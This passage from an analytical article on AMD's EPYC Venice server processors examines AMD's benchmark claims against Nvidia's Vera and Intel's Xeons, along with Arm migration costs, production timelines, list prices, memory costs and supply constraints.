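|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPECrate 2017 integer | 1.47 | 1.60 | 2.40 | 1.50 |
| Server-side Java | 2.34 | 2.93 | 3.76 | 1.28 |
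| NGINX web server | 1.18 | 2.37 | 3.30 | 1.39 |
| Redis | 1.31 | 2.23 | 3.10 | 1.39 |
| Memcached | 0.93 | 2.49 | 3.47 | 1.39 |
| Database transactions | 1.99 | 2.91 | 4.05 | 1.39 |
| Geometric mean | 1.46 | 2.37 | 3.30 | 1.39 |

The ratio of Venice's result to Turin's is the same in four very different programs. Measured ratios would be unlikely to match so closely, so AMD probably calculated Venice's results for those four by multiplying Turin's by a single factor.

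Tom's Hardware's *AMD fires back at Nvidia* objects that performance doesn't grow in proportion to the number of nodes, because networking, heat and power limit it. This is a good reason to distrust the total for any one rack. It matters less for the ratio between AMD and Vera racks, since both face the same limits and separate web or database servers depend little on each other. The single-node estimates are the bigger weakness in the comparison.

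### Changing one input at a time

The next table replaces AMD's inputs with other values.

| Input | AMD's value | New value | Venice rack compared with Vera rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | | | 3.30 |
| Vera's performance compared with Grace's | 1.63 | 2.00 | 2.69 |
| Venice's performance compared with Turin's | 1.66 | 1.50 | 2.98 |
| Power of a Venice node compared with a Vera node | 1.41 | 1.94 | 2.40 |
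| All three changes | | | 1.77 |

The 2.00 is a round number for illustration. The 1.50 is Venice's average gain in AMD's July workload tests. The 1.94 comes from AMD's July footnotes, which list 185 kilowatts for a rack with 256 Veras (723 watts per processor) and 269 kilowatts for GIGABYTE's rack with 192 Venices (1,403 watts per processor). The racks may differ in memory and other equipment, so 1.94 is no more certain than 1.41. But the claim depends directly on AMD's estimates of node power, which changed a lot within six weeks.

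### How Phoronix tested Vera

The factor of 1.63 comes from tests by the Linux hardware site Phoronix. Its founder, Michael Larabel, published them on May 26, 2026, in *NVIDIA Vera CPU Benchmarks* (Larabel, 2026), months before Nvidia planned to produce Vera in volume. Nvidia had invited Phoronix to its Santa Clara headquarters and chose the tests, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Vera CPU tested in common Linux benchmarks*.

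Larabel tested one Vera, an engineering sample with a 450-watt power rating and 768 GB of memory. In *We wstępnych testach Nvidia Vera pokonała najnowsze Xeony i EPYCi*, Wedelek (2026) reports that Larabel compared it with three Turin models (the 128-core EPYC 9755, the 64-core 9575F and the 9475F) and with servers using one or two Intel Xeon 6980P processors. A reader commenting on that article says Nvidia didn't allow measurements of power or clock speed.

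According to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Vera CPU With 88 Olympus “Arm” Cores Outperforms AMD EPYC*, Vera was on average 63 percent faster than Grace, 10 percent faster than the EPYC 9575F and 55 percent faster than the Xeon. The 9575F has 64 cores and a 400-watt rating, so Vera's 10 percent lead came with 38 percent more cores and 12.5 percent more rated power. The results don't include the 192-core Turin, the model in AMD's rack comparison.

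Vera did best at compiling code. Digital Today reports that one Vera roughly matched two EPYC 9575Fs in these tests and built a standard Linux kernel in about 20 seconds. In a much larger kernel build, servers with two EPYCs were slightly ahead.

AMD applied the average of these tests, 1.63, to six other workloads on servers with two processors. Nvidia presumably picked tests that suit Vera, which would make 1.63 too high. But it could also be too low, because some of the tests may not have used every core. Vera has 88 cores with two threads each, while Grace has 72 with one thread each, so a program that uses the whole chip could gain more than 63 percent.

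Phoronix later tested a server with two Veras, mostly on scientific programs. TweakPC's *NVIDIA* reported in October that Vera did especially well in programs that read a lot of data from memory. The EPYC processors in the comparison were again the 64-core and 128-core Turins.

### Scores on SPEC CPU 2026

Nvidia published its own results in July, shortly before AMD's launch event. In its tests, two Veras scored 925 on the integer part of SPECrate 2026, and two EPYC 9755s scored 898. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia deep dives Vera CPU for AI data centers* reports that Nvidia compiled the programs for both systems with GCC 15.2.

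AMD then ran the suite on Venice with the same compiler and scored 2,070 with two EPYC 9996s and 1,210 with two 96-core high-frequency processors. All of these scores are labeled "estimated", but according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD exec was ‘very happy’ to see Nvidia‘s Vera performance results*, they come from real runs that neither company submitted for review. AMD took Vera's score from Nvidia rather than testing the chip.

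AMD repeated the comparison in a September white paper, still using the July results, and added the Xeon 6980P. *AMD shares first official benchmarks for EPYC 'Venice' CPUs, targets Nvidia*, a Tom's Hardware article on the white paper, puts Venice's lead over the Xeon at 2.37 times, which implies a Xeon score of about 873. For some other comparisons with Vera, AMD combined data from different sources and different major versions of GCC, which can change results considerably.

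The table divides each score by the number of cores and by the rated power of both processors.

| Two processors | Score | Rated power of each | Score per core | Score per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPYC 9996, 256 cores | 2,070 | 600 W | 4.04 | 1.73 |
| Venice, 96 high-frequency cores | 1,210 | 600 W | 6.30 | 1.01 |
| Vera, 88 cores | 925 | 450 W | 5.26 | 1.03 |
| EPYC 9755, 128 cores | 898 | 500 W | 3.51 | 0.90 |
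| Xeon 6980P, 128 cores | about 873 | 500 W | 3.41 | 0.87 |

AMD's two claims are correct as arithmetic:

2,070 ÷ 925 = 2.24 times the throughput

6.30 ÷ 5.26 = 1.20 times the throughput per core

(Tom's Hardware puts the lead per core at 18.8 percent, but only because it rounded the two scores before dividing them.)

No single Venice model beats Nvidia's Vera on both per-core performance and work per watt. The EPYC 9996 has 2.9 times as many cores as Vera, so its total throughput is higher even though each core does 23 percent less work. It also does 1.68 times as much work per rated watt. The 96-core version has faster cores than Vera but does slightly less work per watt.

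The 96-core score also depends on a 600-watt limit. At the EPYC 9686F's 500 watts, the cube rule for clock speed and power gives a speed about 6 percent lower:

(500 ÷ 600)^(1/3) = 0.94

1.20 × 0.94 = 1.13

The 9686F should therefore lead Vera by about 13 percent per core and about 11 percent per watt. These are rough estimates, but Tom's Hardware also found the 9686F faster than Vera in outside tests in November.

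The choice of compiler favours Nvidia somewhat. ServeTheHome's *Diving Deeper on NVIDIA’s Vera CPU* found official results above 1,000 for two EPYC 9755s with AMD's own compiler, compared with Nvidia's measured 898. *Normalizing NVIDIA Vera Benchmarks to AMD EPYC Turin A Framework*, also from ServeTheHome, puts the difference at about 16 percent. If AMD's compiler helped Venice as much, two EPYC 9996s would score about 2,400, or 2.6 times Vera's score. Arm chip makers prefer GCC because they have worked on optimising it and because most programmers use it. The 2.24 ratio is more relevant to customers who compile with GCC.

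### What the July scores mean for the June model

For SPECrate 2017, AMD estimated 4,900 points for two EPYC 9996s and 1,459 for two Veras, using the June method for Vera. The newer suite gives a much smaller lead:

2017 suite, with Vera estimated: 4,900 ÷ 1,459 = 3.36

2026 suite, with Vera tested: 2,070 ÷ 925 = 2.24

Dividing these by the node power ratio of 1.41 gives rack ratios of 2.38 and 1.59. The first nearly matches the 2.40 in AMD's June table.

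The two suites contain different programs, and AMD's estimate for Venice on the 2017 suite assumes AMD's own compiler, so some of the gap is unrelated to Vera. But the Xeon results also suggest that AMD's estimate for Vera was most likely too low. The Xeon 6980P's best published score on the 2017 suite, 2,510, is 72 percent higher than that estimate, yet on the 2026 suite the Xeon is about 6 percent behind Vera. Intel's heavily tuned compiler may explain part of this difference.

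AMD's June paper even contains a better estimate. In a separate table for SPECrate 2017, AMD projected that a 96-core Venice would beat Vera by 11 percent per core. According to its July estimates, the 256-core model has 68 percent of the 96-core model's score per core. Together these give

1.11 × 0.68 × (256 ÷ 88) = 2.20

times Vera's throughput, close to the 2.24 AMD found in July. The rack table, in the same document and for the same benchmark, needs a ratio of 3.38. AMD must have used different assumptions for the two tables.

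The July scores don't cover the other five workloads, where AMD's June lead was larger. Web servers and databases may suit Venice better than the SPEC programs do. But without tests of Vera on those workloads, the 3.3 figure is only a rough projection, and AMD itself calls the results a "directional comparison".

### Nvidia's case for Vera

Nvidia argues that total throughput is the wrong goal for a processor that runs AI agents. An agent alternates between an accelerator, where the language model runs, and a processor, where it compiles code or searches a database. One session can go back and forth hundreds of times, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Vera CPU Performance Claims And Olympus Core Architecture Revealed*, and each step must wait for the previous one. If a session has 300 processor steps of half a second each, a 20 percent faster core cuts the total processor time from 150 seconds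 to 125. More cores let more agents run at once but don't make each agent finish sooner.

Nvidia describes Vera as a "max single-threaded CPU at scale" (Ferreira, 2026, *Nvidia touts Vera CPU's single-threaded performance as its agentic AI advantage*). In Nvidia's tests with one copy of each program, Vera beat the EPYC 9755 in every integer program of the 2026 suite. The comparison favored Vera because the 9755 reaches only 4.1 GHz, while other Turin processors reach 5 GHz. ServeTheHome concluded that Vera would still lead after adjusting for the higher clock speed.

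When all cores are busy, Vera's lead depends more on which EPYC chip it is compared with. In Nvidia's test, Vera scores 50 percent higher per core than the 9755. From official results, ServeTheHome calculated 4.8 to 5.0 points per core for the EPYC 9575F, which reduces Vera's lead to between 6 and 10 percent. AMD's 96-core Venice overtakes Vera in per-core score. Nvidia prefers this measure because a server for agents runs many of them at once, and their cores compete for power, cache and memory. But AMD's 1.2 figure doesn't show which chip is faster when only one core is working, because it compares them with all cores busy.

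Memory bandwidth is Vera's second advantage. Its 1.2 TB/s gives each core

1,200 GB/s ÷ 88 = 13.6 GB/s

compared with 4.8 GB/s in the 128-core Turin and 6.4 GB/s in the 256-core Venice. NVIDIA claims more than four times the bandwidth per core of traditional x86 processors. The specifications of the 128-core Turin account for only 2.8 times, so the rest must come from how close each chip gets to its theoretical peak. Vera reached 90 percent in Phoronix's test.

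AMD can increase memory bandwidth per core by using fewer cores. A 96-core Venice has 17.1 GB/s per core with MRDIMMs, more than Vera, but only 10.7 GB/s with ordinary RDIMMs. XPU.pub also says AMD can match Vera's bandwidth per core with DDR5.

Vera's LPDDR5X memory also saves power. NVIDIA says it uses less than 30 watts, compared with more than 100 watts for ordinary DDR5, although Wedelek gives 50 watts for the tested system. These watts aren't part of the processor ratings in the SPEC comparison. Adding Nvidia's figures changes the scores per watt to

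Vera: 925 ÷ (2 × 480 W) = 0.96

EPYC 9996: 2,070 ÷ (2 × 700 W) = 1.48

Venice's lead per watt then shrinks from 1.68 to 1.53 times. It could shrink further, because a Venice server has 16 modules per processor and MRDIMMs use extra power for their buffers. Vera's low-power memory limits it to 1.5 TB, while a Venice processor can have 4 TB with the largest modules now available, though the amount per core is similar.

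Nvidia's third argument is that Vera's cores never have to fetch data from a cache on another chiplet, because all 88 sit on one die and share a 164 MB cache. Nvidia demonstrated this with PageRank, the algorithm Google developed to rank web pages, which jumps around in a large network of links. ServeTheHome reports that Vera ran it 29.3 times as fast with 32 cores as with one, while the Turin system ran it a little over 10 times as fast.

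The 128-core Turin has eight cores per chiplet, so a 32-core job needs at least four chiplets. On the 256-core Venice, the same job fits on a single chiplet with 128 MB of shared cache. The difference should therefore be smaller on Venice, at least for jobs of up to 32 cores, since larger jobs still have to cross between chiplets. Nvidia accepted a lower core count to keep everything on one die, and its executive Ian Buck told Tom's Hardware that this choice "will come at the cost of the legacy workload".

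Vera could be weaker on programs that rely on vector arithmetic. Its vector units are 128 bits wide, compared with 512 bits in Zen 6. In the published 2026 results, two 192-core Turins beat two Veras by 31 percent overall but by 120 percent on the chess engine Stockfish, which relies heavily on vector instructions. Nvidia released no floating-point scores with its July results.

Cozma and Lam (2026), in *NVIDIA’s Vera Whitepaper Has a Thread Loose*, consider Olympus an impressive core but Nvidia's comparisons with x86 poor. They object, for example, that Nvidia relabelled four ordinary SPEC programs as "agentic benchmarks". They also say Nvidia's drawing wrongly shows an x86 core's two threads taking turns, when instructions from both can execute in the same cycle.

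### Which Intel processor to compare with

AMD's main Intel opponent is the Xeon 6980P, from a family code-named Granite Rapids. It has 128 performance cores, Intel's larger and faster type, and came out in 2024, the same year as Turin. In AMD's July workload tests, the EPYC 9996 averaged 2.74 times the Xeon's performance. On SPECrate 2017 the lead is smaller:

4,900 ÷ 2,510 = 1.95

Venice has twice as many cores as the Xeon and scores about the same per core (9.6 points versus 9.8), so its advantage in this benchmark comes from having more cores. Its rated power is only 20 percent higher, which makes it 1.63 times as efficient. The Xeon's score is a tuned, published result, whereas Venice's is an AMD estimate.

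The memory configurations also favoured AMD in the workload tests. AMD tested the Xeon with 6,400 MT/s modules, which provide 614 GB/s over 12 channels. AMD says Xeon 6 processors support 8,800 MT/s MRDIMMs and 845 GB/s, which is 38 percent more. Venice didn't have its fastest memory either, but its 8,000 MT/s RDIMMs provided 1,024 GB/s.

For customers who want as many cores as possible, Intel's newer Clearwater Forest is the more relevant rival. Intel sells it as Xeon 6+, with 144 to 288 efficiency cores, which are smaller and slower than performance cores and run one thread each. The largest model, the 450-watt Xeon 6990E+, has 0.64 cores per watt, more than the EPYC 9996's 0.43 and the same as the 400-watt EPYC 9956.

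Intel's Clearwater Forest chip, the Xeon 6990E+, has more cores than Venice but isn't faster. ServeTheHome found that Clearwater Forest does well in SPECrate 2026 throughput but suggested that it doesn't beat the 192-core Turin. If so, the EPYC 9996, which is 1.71 times as fast as that Turin, is at least 1.71 times as fast as the Xeon 6990E+. Per rated watt, its lead would be at least 1.28 times, well below the roughly 2 times implied by AMD's September comparison with the 6980P. Venice's lead could be larger than these minimums if both chips were tested with the same compiler.

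Claims about density also depend on which competitor AMD chooses. In June, AMD advertised more than 36,000 Venice cores per rack, compared with about 22,500 for Vera. Nvidia specifies 22,528 cores for its Vera rack, from 256 processors. But Intel had proposed a rack with 36,864 cores, according to Futurum Group's *Can AMD EPYC Extend Its Lead Over Vera and Xeon*. At 288 cores per processor, that would be 128 Clearwater Forest chips. AMD regained the lead with the Venice racks it listed in July, which hold up to 49,152 cores, but core counts ignore the differences between efficiency cores and Zen 6c cores.

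Diamond Rapids, the successor to Granite Rapids, is due in 2027. It will again use performance cores, so it will compete with the high-frequency Venice models as well as the larger ones. Zen 7 is not due until 2028, so Diamond Rapids will be Intel's main competitor to Venice for much of Venice's time as AMD's current product. A company buying servers in late 2026 has to choose among Venice, Clearwater Forest and the two-year-old Granite Rapids. A company that can wait a year will also be able to consider Diamond Rapids, which will compete more closely with Venice.

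### The cost of moving from x86 to Arm

Vera can't run programs compiled for AMD and Intel processors, a disadvantage that no benchmark measures. Those processors execute x86 instructions, while Vera executes Arm instructions. Each program must be recompiled for Arm, and a company without the source code must ask its supplier for an Arm version.

In its architecture paper, AMD lists the work this can involve. Programmers may have to change source code and check every library the program depends on. Administrators have to rebuild system images and automation scripts, retest performance and confirm that suppliers support the new version. A company making the change may run both kinds of server side by side during the transition. AMD adds that many of the problems are outside the program itself, in drivers, monitoring tools, packaging scripts and test systems.

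When one core writes several values to memory, x86 guarantees that other cores see the writes in order. Arm processors may make them visible in a different order unless the program includes instructions to preserve the original order. A multithreaded program that lacks one of these instructions can run correctly on x86 for years and then fail occasionally on Arm.

Moving to Arm isn't expensive for many customers, though AMD has an interest in making it sound that way. Linux and most widely used open-source server software already run on Arm, partly because Amazon has offered its Graviton processors for years. Programs in languages such as Python often need no changes if their libraries have Arm versions. According to Tom's Hardware, Meta already runs servers with Nvidia's Arm-based Grace processors and no accelerators.

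The cost per server of moving software to Arm depends mostly on how many servers run it. If a move costs $1 million, a company with 100 servers pays $10,000 for each, and a cloud company with 50,000 servers pays $20. The first company would need a very large advantage from Vera to justify the move, while a gain of a few percent could be enough for the second. New software for AI agents is even cheaper to put on Arm, because its developers can build it for both x86 and Arm from the start. But the tools those agents call are often older x86 programs, which is a central argument AMD makes for running agents on EPYC.

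## Production, delivery and price

When Su showed Venice in January, AMD had working samples but no processors for sale. On May 21, AMD announced a production ramp, in which a factory goes from small batches to full output. TSMC had begun making 2nm chips in volume late in 2025. According to Tom's Hardware's *AMD begins production ramp of 256-core EPYC Venice*, TSMC was expanding output at five 2nm factories during 2026, and Apple had reportedly secured most of the early capacity.

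When AMD presented the models and their specifications at the July launch, it showed a slide headed "In Production Today", meaning that the factory was already making the chip for sale. On the same slide, AMD promised servers and cloud instances only from the fourth quarter, when ordinary customers would be able to buy a server with the chip or rent a virtual machine running on one.

These steps are usually several months apart. A wafer spends a long time in the factory, and packaging companies then join the dies and test the result. Server makers also need new circuit boards, because Turin's boards have a different socket and only 12 memory channels.

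According to Kovar, Su told analysts on November 3 that AMD had begun "revenue shipments" of Venice in the third quarter. Customers pay for these shipments, unlike samples.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January 2026 | AMD shows a working sample |
| May 2026 | AMD announces the production ramp in Taiwan |
| July 2026 | Launch |
| Third quarter of 2026 | First paid shipments |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | First servers from manufacturers due; cloud companies install Venice |
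| Early 2027 | Cloud instances due |
| First half of 2027 | SP8 models due |
| Second half of 2027 | Venice-X and Verano due |

Cloud instances running on Venice have been delayed. In July AMD promised them from the fourth quarter, but in November Su said that cloud companies were installing Venice that quarter and planned to offer instances in early 2027.

### What a buyer could get in early December 2026

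Availability was limited to the SP7 models without stacked cache, and mostly to large customers. AMD didn't specify in its November statement which of these models it had shipped. Cloud companies and AI developers were already receiving processors, while other companies had to wait for the first servers from manufacturers. Su said these servers were "on track for availability this quarter", which had about three weeks left. Tom's Hardware had tested the 256-core EPYC 9996 and the 96-core 9686F in November, but reviewers often get chips before customers do.

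XPU.pub reports that AMD plans to start shipping the smaller SP8 models in the first half of 2027, although AMD's website already lists their specifications and prices. On November 10, Chiappetta listed the wait for Venice-X and Verano among the drawbacks of the series.

Manufacturers have committed to more than 240 Venice platforms, 20 percent more than for Turin. A platform is a server design that can sell in any quantity, so the count measures how much choice buyers will have, not how many processors they have ordered.

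One of the designs is Helion, a rack without accelerators (easily confused with Helios). It holds up to 144 Venice processors, and Su expected the first systems to ship in the fourth quarter. With the 256-core model it has

144 × 512 = 73,728 threads

### List prices

AMD has published prices for many models, though Chiappetta's November article still gave the price as "TBD". AMD lists the EPYC 9996 at $14,904. A footnote in an AMD infographic gives the same price with benchmark results as of July 22, so AMD had probably set it by the launch.

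These prices are per processor for orders of 1,000. Cloud companies that buy far more usually negotiate discounts, and a company that buys a few servers pays the manufacturer's price for the complete machine.

| Processor | Socket | Cores | List price | Price per core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPYC 9996 | SP7 | 256 | $14,904 | $58 |
| EPYC 9966 | SP7 | 192 | $14,079 | $73 |
| EPYC 9746 | SP8 | 128 | $11,679 | $91 |
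| EPYC 9736 | SP8 | 128 | $10,639 | $83 |
| EPYC 9526 | SP8 | 64 | $7,123 | $111 |
| EPYC 9256 | SP8 | 24 | $2,501 | $104 |
| EPYC 9965 (Turin) | SP5 | 192 | $11,988 | $62 |
| Xeon 6980P (Intel) | | 128 | $13,955 | $109 |

The EPYC 9996 costs 24 percent more than the largest Turin. At the median gain in AMD's own tests, 1.57 times, a buyer gets

1.57 ÷ 1.24 = 1.27

times the performance per dollar spent on processors. For OpenSSL encryption, where Venice was 1.29 times as fast, the improvement is only 4 percent.

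AMD also advertises the most AI agents per dollar, again using thread count as a proxy for agents. A thread costs $29 on the EPYC 9996, $31 on the largest Turin and $55 on the Xeon. By this measure the gain over Turin is 7 percent, so the claim rests mainly on the comparison with Intel.

AMD charges only 5.5 percent less for the 192-core EPYC 9966 than for the 9996, which has a third more cores. The 9966 makes sense for customers who pay for software per core or want more power and memory bandwidth for each core.

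AMD has two 128-core SP8 models and charges $1,040 more for the one with more cache. The EPYC 9746 has 512 MB of L3, compared with 256 MB in the cheaper 9736. The 9746 also has slightly higher clock speeds and is rated at 400 watts rather than 360.

### The cost of filling 16 memory channels

The price of the processor doesn't include memory, and a server reaches full bandwidth only with a module in every channel. Sixteen modules cost as much as the EPYC 9996 when each one costs

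$14,904 ÷ 16 = $931.50

That is $14.55 per gigabyte for a 64 GB module and $7.28 for a 128 GB module. The next table shows the total at three assumed prices, which are round numbers rather than quotes because DRAM prices have moved quickly during the shortage.

| 16 modules of | Total memory | At $10 per GB | At $15 per GB | At $20 per GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 GB | 1 TB | $10,240 | $15,360 | $20,480 |
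| 128 GB | 2 TB | $20,480 | $30,720 | $40,960 |
| 256 GB | 4 TB | $40,960 | $61,440 | $81,920 |

With 1 TB, either the memory or the processor can cost more, but 1 TB is only 2 GB for each of the 512 threads. Cloud companies often offer 4 GB per vCPU, which requires 2 TB, and then the memory costs more than the processor at all three prices. MRDIMMs would raise the cost further because of their buffer chips.

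At $15 per gigabyte, replacing half of 2 TB of memory with flash through MEXT would save $15,360, slightly more than the processor's list price. The cost of the flash drives and MEXT's software would offset part of that saving.

An SP8 server needs only eight memory modules to fill its channels. Eight 64 GB modules give a 128-core processor 512 GB, or 4 GB per core, the same ratio as an EPYC 9996 with 1 TB. A company with modest needs can therefore start by spending half as much on memory.

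### Why demand for server processors rose

AI agents add to demand because the scripts, compilers and databases they use run on ordinary processors. Accelerators work best when repeating one calculation on thousands of numbers, so they are poorly suited to these jobs, which have many different steps and frequent branches.

AMD's July slides divide the resulting demand into three parts. AI servers need host processors. Agents need "sandboxes", isolated environments in which a faulty command can't damage other systems. The web servers, databases and storage that agents use also need more capacity, because software can send requests much faster than people. If an employee makes 20 database queries an hour and an agent makes 20 a minute, one agent puts as much load on the database as 60 employees.

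TweakTown's *AMD EPYC dominates the server market with a record 46.2% revenue share* reports Su's prediction that data centres may soon move towards one CPU for every GPU, though TweakTown considers this some way off. A Helios rack has 18 CPUs for its 72 accelerators, or one for every four, so its owner would need 54 more CPUs in other servers to reach Su's ratio.

AMD profits from this forecast, but its main competitor, Intel, also reports rapid growth. Intel's data centre revenue rose 59 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to Martin's *Intel’s CPU Market Share Falls To 31-Year Low* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Intel reclaims overall CPU market share for the first time since 2025* reports that server processor unit sales rose 20 percent year on year in the third quarter, and Jon Peddie Research's *Third-quarter client CPU shipments declined* (2026) puts them at 8.13 million. None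 of these figures separates agents from other uses.

Companies also replace old servers to save power and space. According to Itdaily, AMD calculates that 82 servers with the EPYC 9996 can do the work of 1,000 with Intel's Xeon Gold 6258R, using up to 77 percent less power. Intel rates that older processor at 205 watts. If every server has two processors, their combined ratings are

1,000 × 2 × 205 W = 410 kW

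82 × 2 × 600 W = 98 kW

a reduction of 76 percent, so the power claim is plausible if 82 servers really are enough. Itdaily treats the calculation as a best case. The 164 new processors would cost $2.4 million at list price, and AMD puts the saving in total costs over five years at up to 40 percent.

### AMD's forecast and its market share

AMD forecasts that the market for data centre processors will grow from about $26 billion in 2025 to about $220 billion in 2030, an average growth rate of about 53 percent a year.

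If unit sales kept growing at 20 percent a year, they would reach only 2.5 times their 2025 level by 2030. The average processor price would then have to rise to 3.4 times its 2025 level for AMD to meet its forecast. Customers are moving to larger models, which raises the average price, but unit sales would almost certainly also have to grow much faster.

AMD's launch slides put its share of server CPU revenue at 46 percent, a Mercury Research figure for the first quarter of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *AMD reaches 46% of server x86 CPU revenue* makes clear that the figure covers only x86 processors, which excludes Arm processors such as Vera and Graviton. The slide omits this qualification.

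AMD earned 46.2 percent of that revenue from about a third of the units. Its average server processor therefore sold for about

(46.2 ÷ 33.3) ÷ (53.8 ÷ 66.7) = 1.7

times the price of Intel's. (TweakTown gives AMD's unit share as only 27.4 percent, which would make the difference larger.)

*AMD Snatches More Server CPU Share As Intel Rallies In Desktop Market* (Lilly, 2026) cites Mercury's figure of 35.5 percent for AMD's share in the third quarter. This is apparently a share of units, so it represents a gain since the first quarter, not a fall from 46 percent.

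Venice contributed little to these gains because paid shipments began only in the third quarter. AMD's data centre revenue rose 97 percent to $8.5 billion in that quarter, and Su said cloud companies had mainly deployed Turin. In a first-quarter report quoted by HotHardware, Mercury partly attributed AMD's rising share of the whole x86 market to Intel's supply constraints. Some customers may return to Intel when it can supply more processors.

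### What limits supply

AMD has also hinted at shortages. In its first-quarter results, AMD (2026) expected server growth to accelerate "as we scale supply to meet demand". When an analyst asked in November whether demand would exceed supply, Su said AMD was working with suppliers to secure wafers, substrates, advanced packaging and memory. Eastmoney's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026) describes supply bottlenecks as a central topic of AMD's earnings call. AMD also said on that call that its server CPU revenue could double in 2027.

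Die size gives a rough estimate of how many wafers Venice needs. A 300 mm wafer has room for about 390 compute dies of 160 mm². With the yield formula from the first section and 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 86 percent of the dies work, enough for 42 processors with eight dies each. At 0.3 defects per square centimetre, which may be closer to the rate for a young process, 68 percent work, enough for 33 processors. The real loss is smaller because AMD can use dies with a few faulty cores in models such as the 168-core EPYC 9846.

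The two market researchers' figures together imply that AMD sold roughly 2.9 million server processors in the third quarter. If all of them had been 256-core Venices, AMD would have needed about 23,000 2nm wafers a month at the better yield. Most customers buy smaller models, so the real requirement is much lower. Sales of Turin also reduce the need for 2nm wafers, since its dies use other processes.

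A shortage of 2nm dies would favour the smaller models, which bring in more revenue per compute chiplet. At list price, AMD receives $1,863 per chiplet for the EPYC 9996, $2,347 for the 9966 and $2,920 for the 9746, assuming six chiplets in the 9966 and four in the 9746. AMD would earn more from the 9996 if packaging were scarce instead, because each processor needs one package however many chiplets it has.

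AMD also plans to make Venice at TSMC's site in Arizona, but this won't ease supply soon. Tom's Hardware expects production in the site's third phase, where construction began in April 2025, and no volume production of 2nm chips there before 2028. AMD plans to introduce Venice's successor, code-named Florence, in 2028. Server processors often stay on sale for years after a successor arrives, so Arizona could still supply customers who want American-made chips. However, the packaging partners AMD named in May are all Taiwanese, so dies made in Arizona might have to be shipped to Taiwan for packaging.
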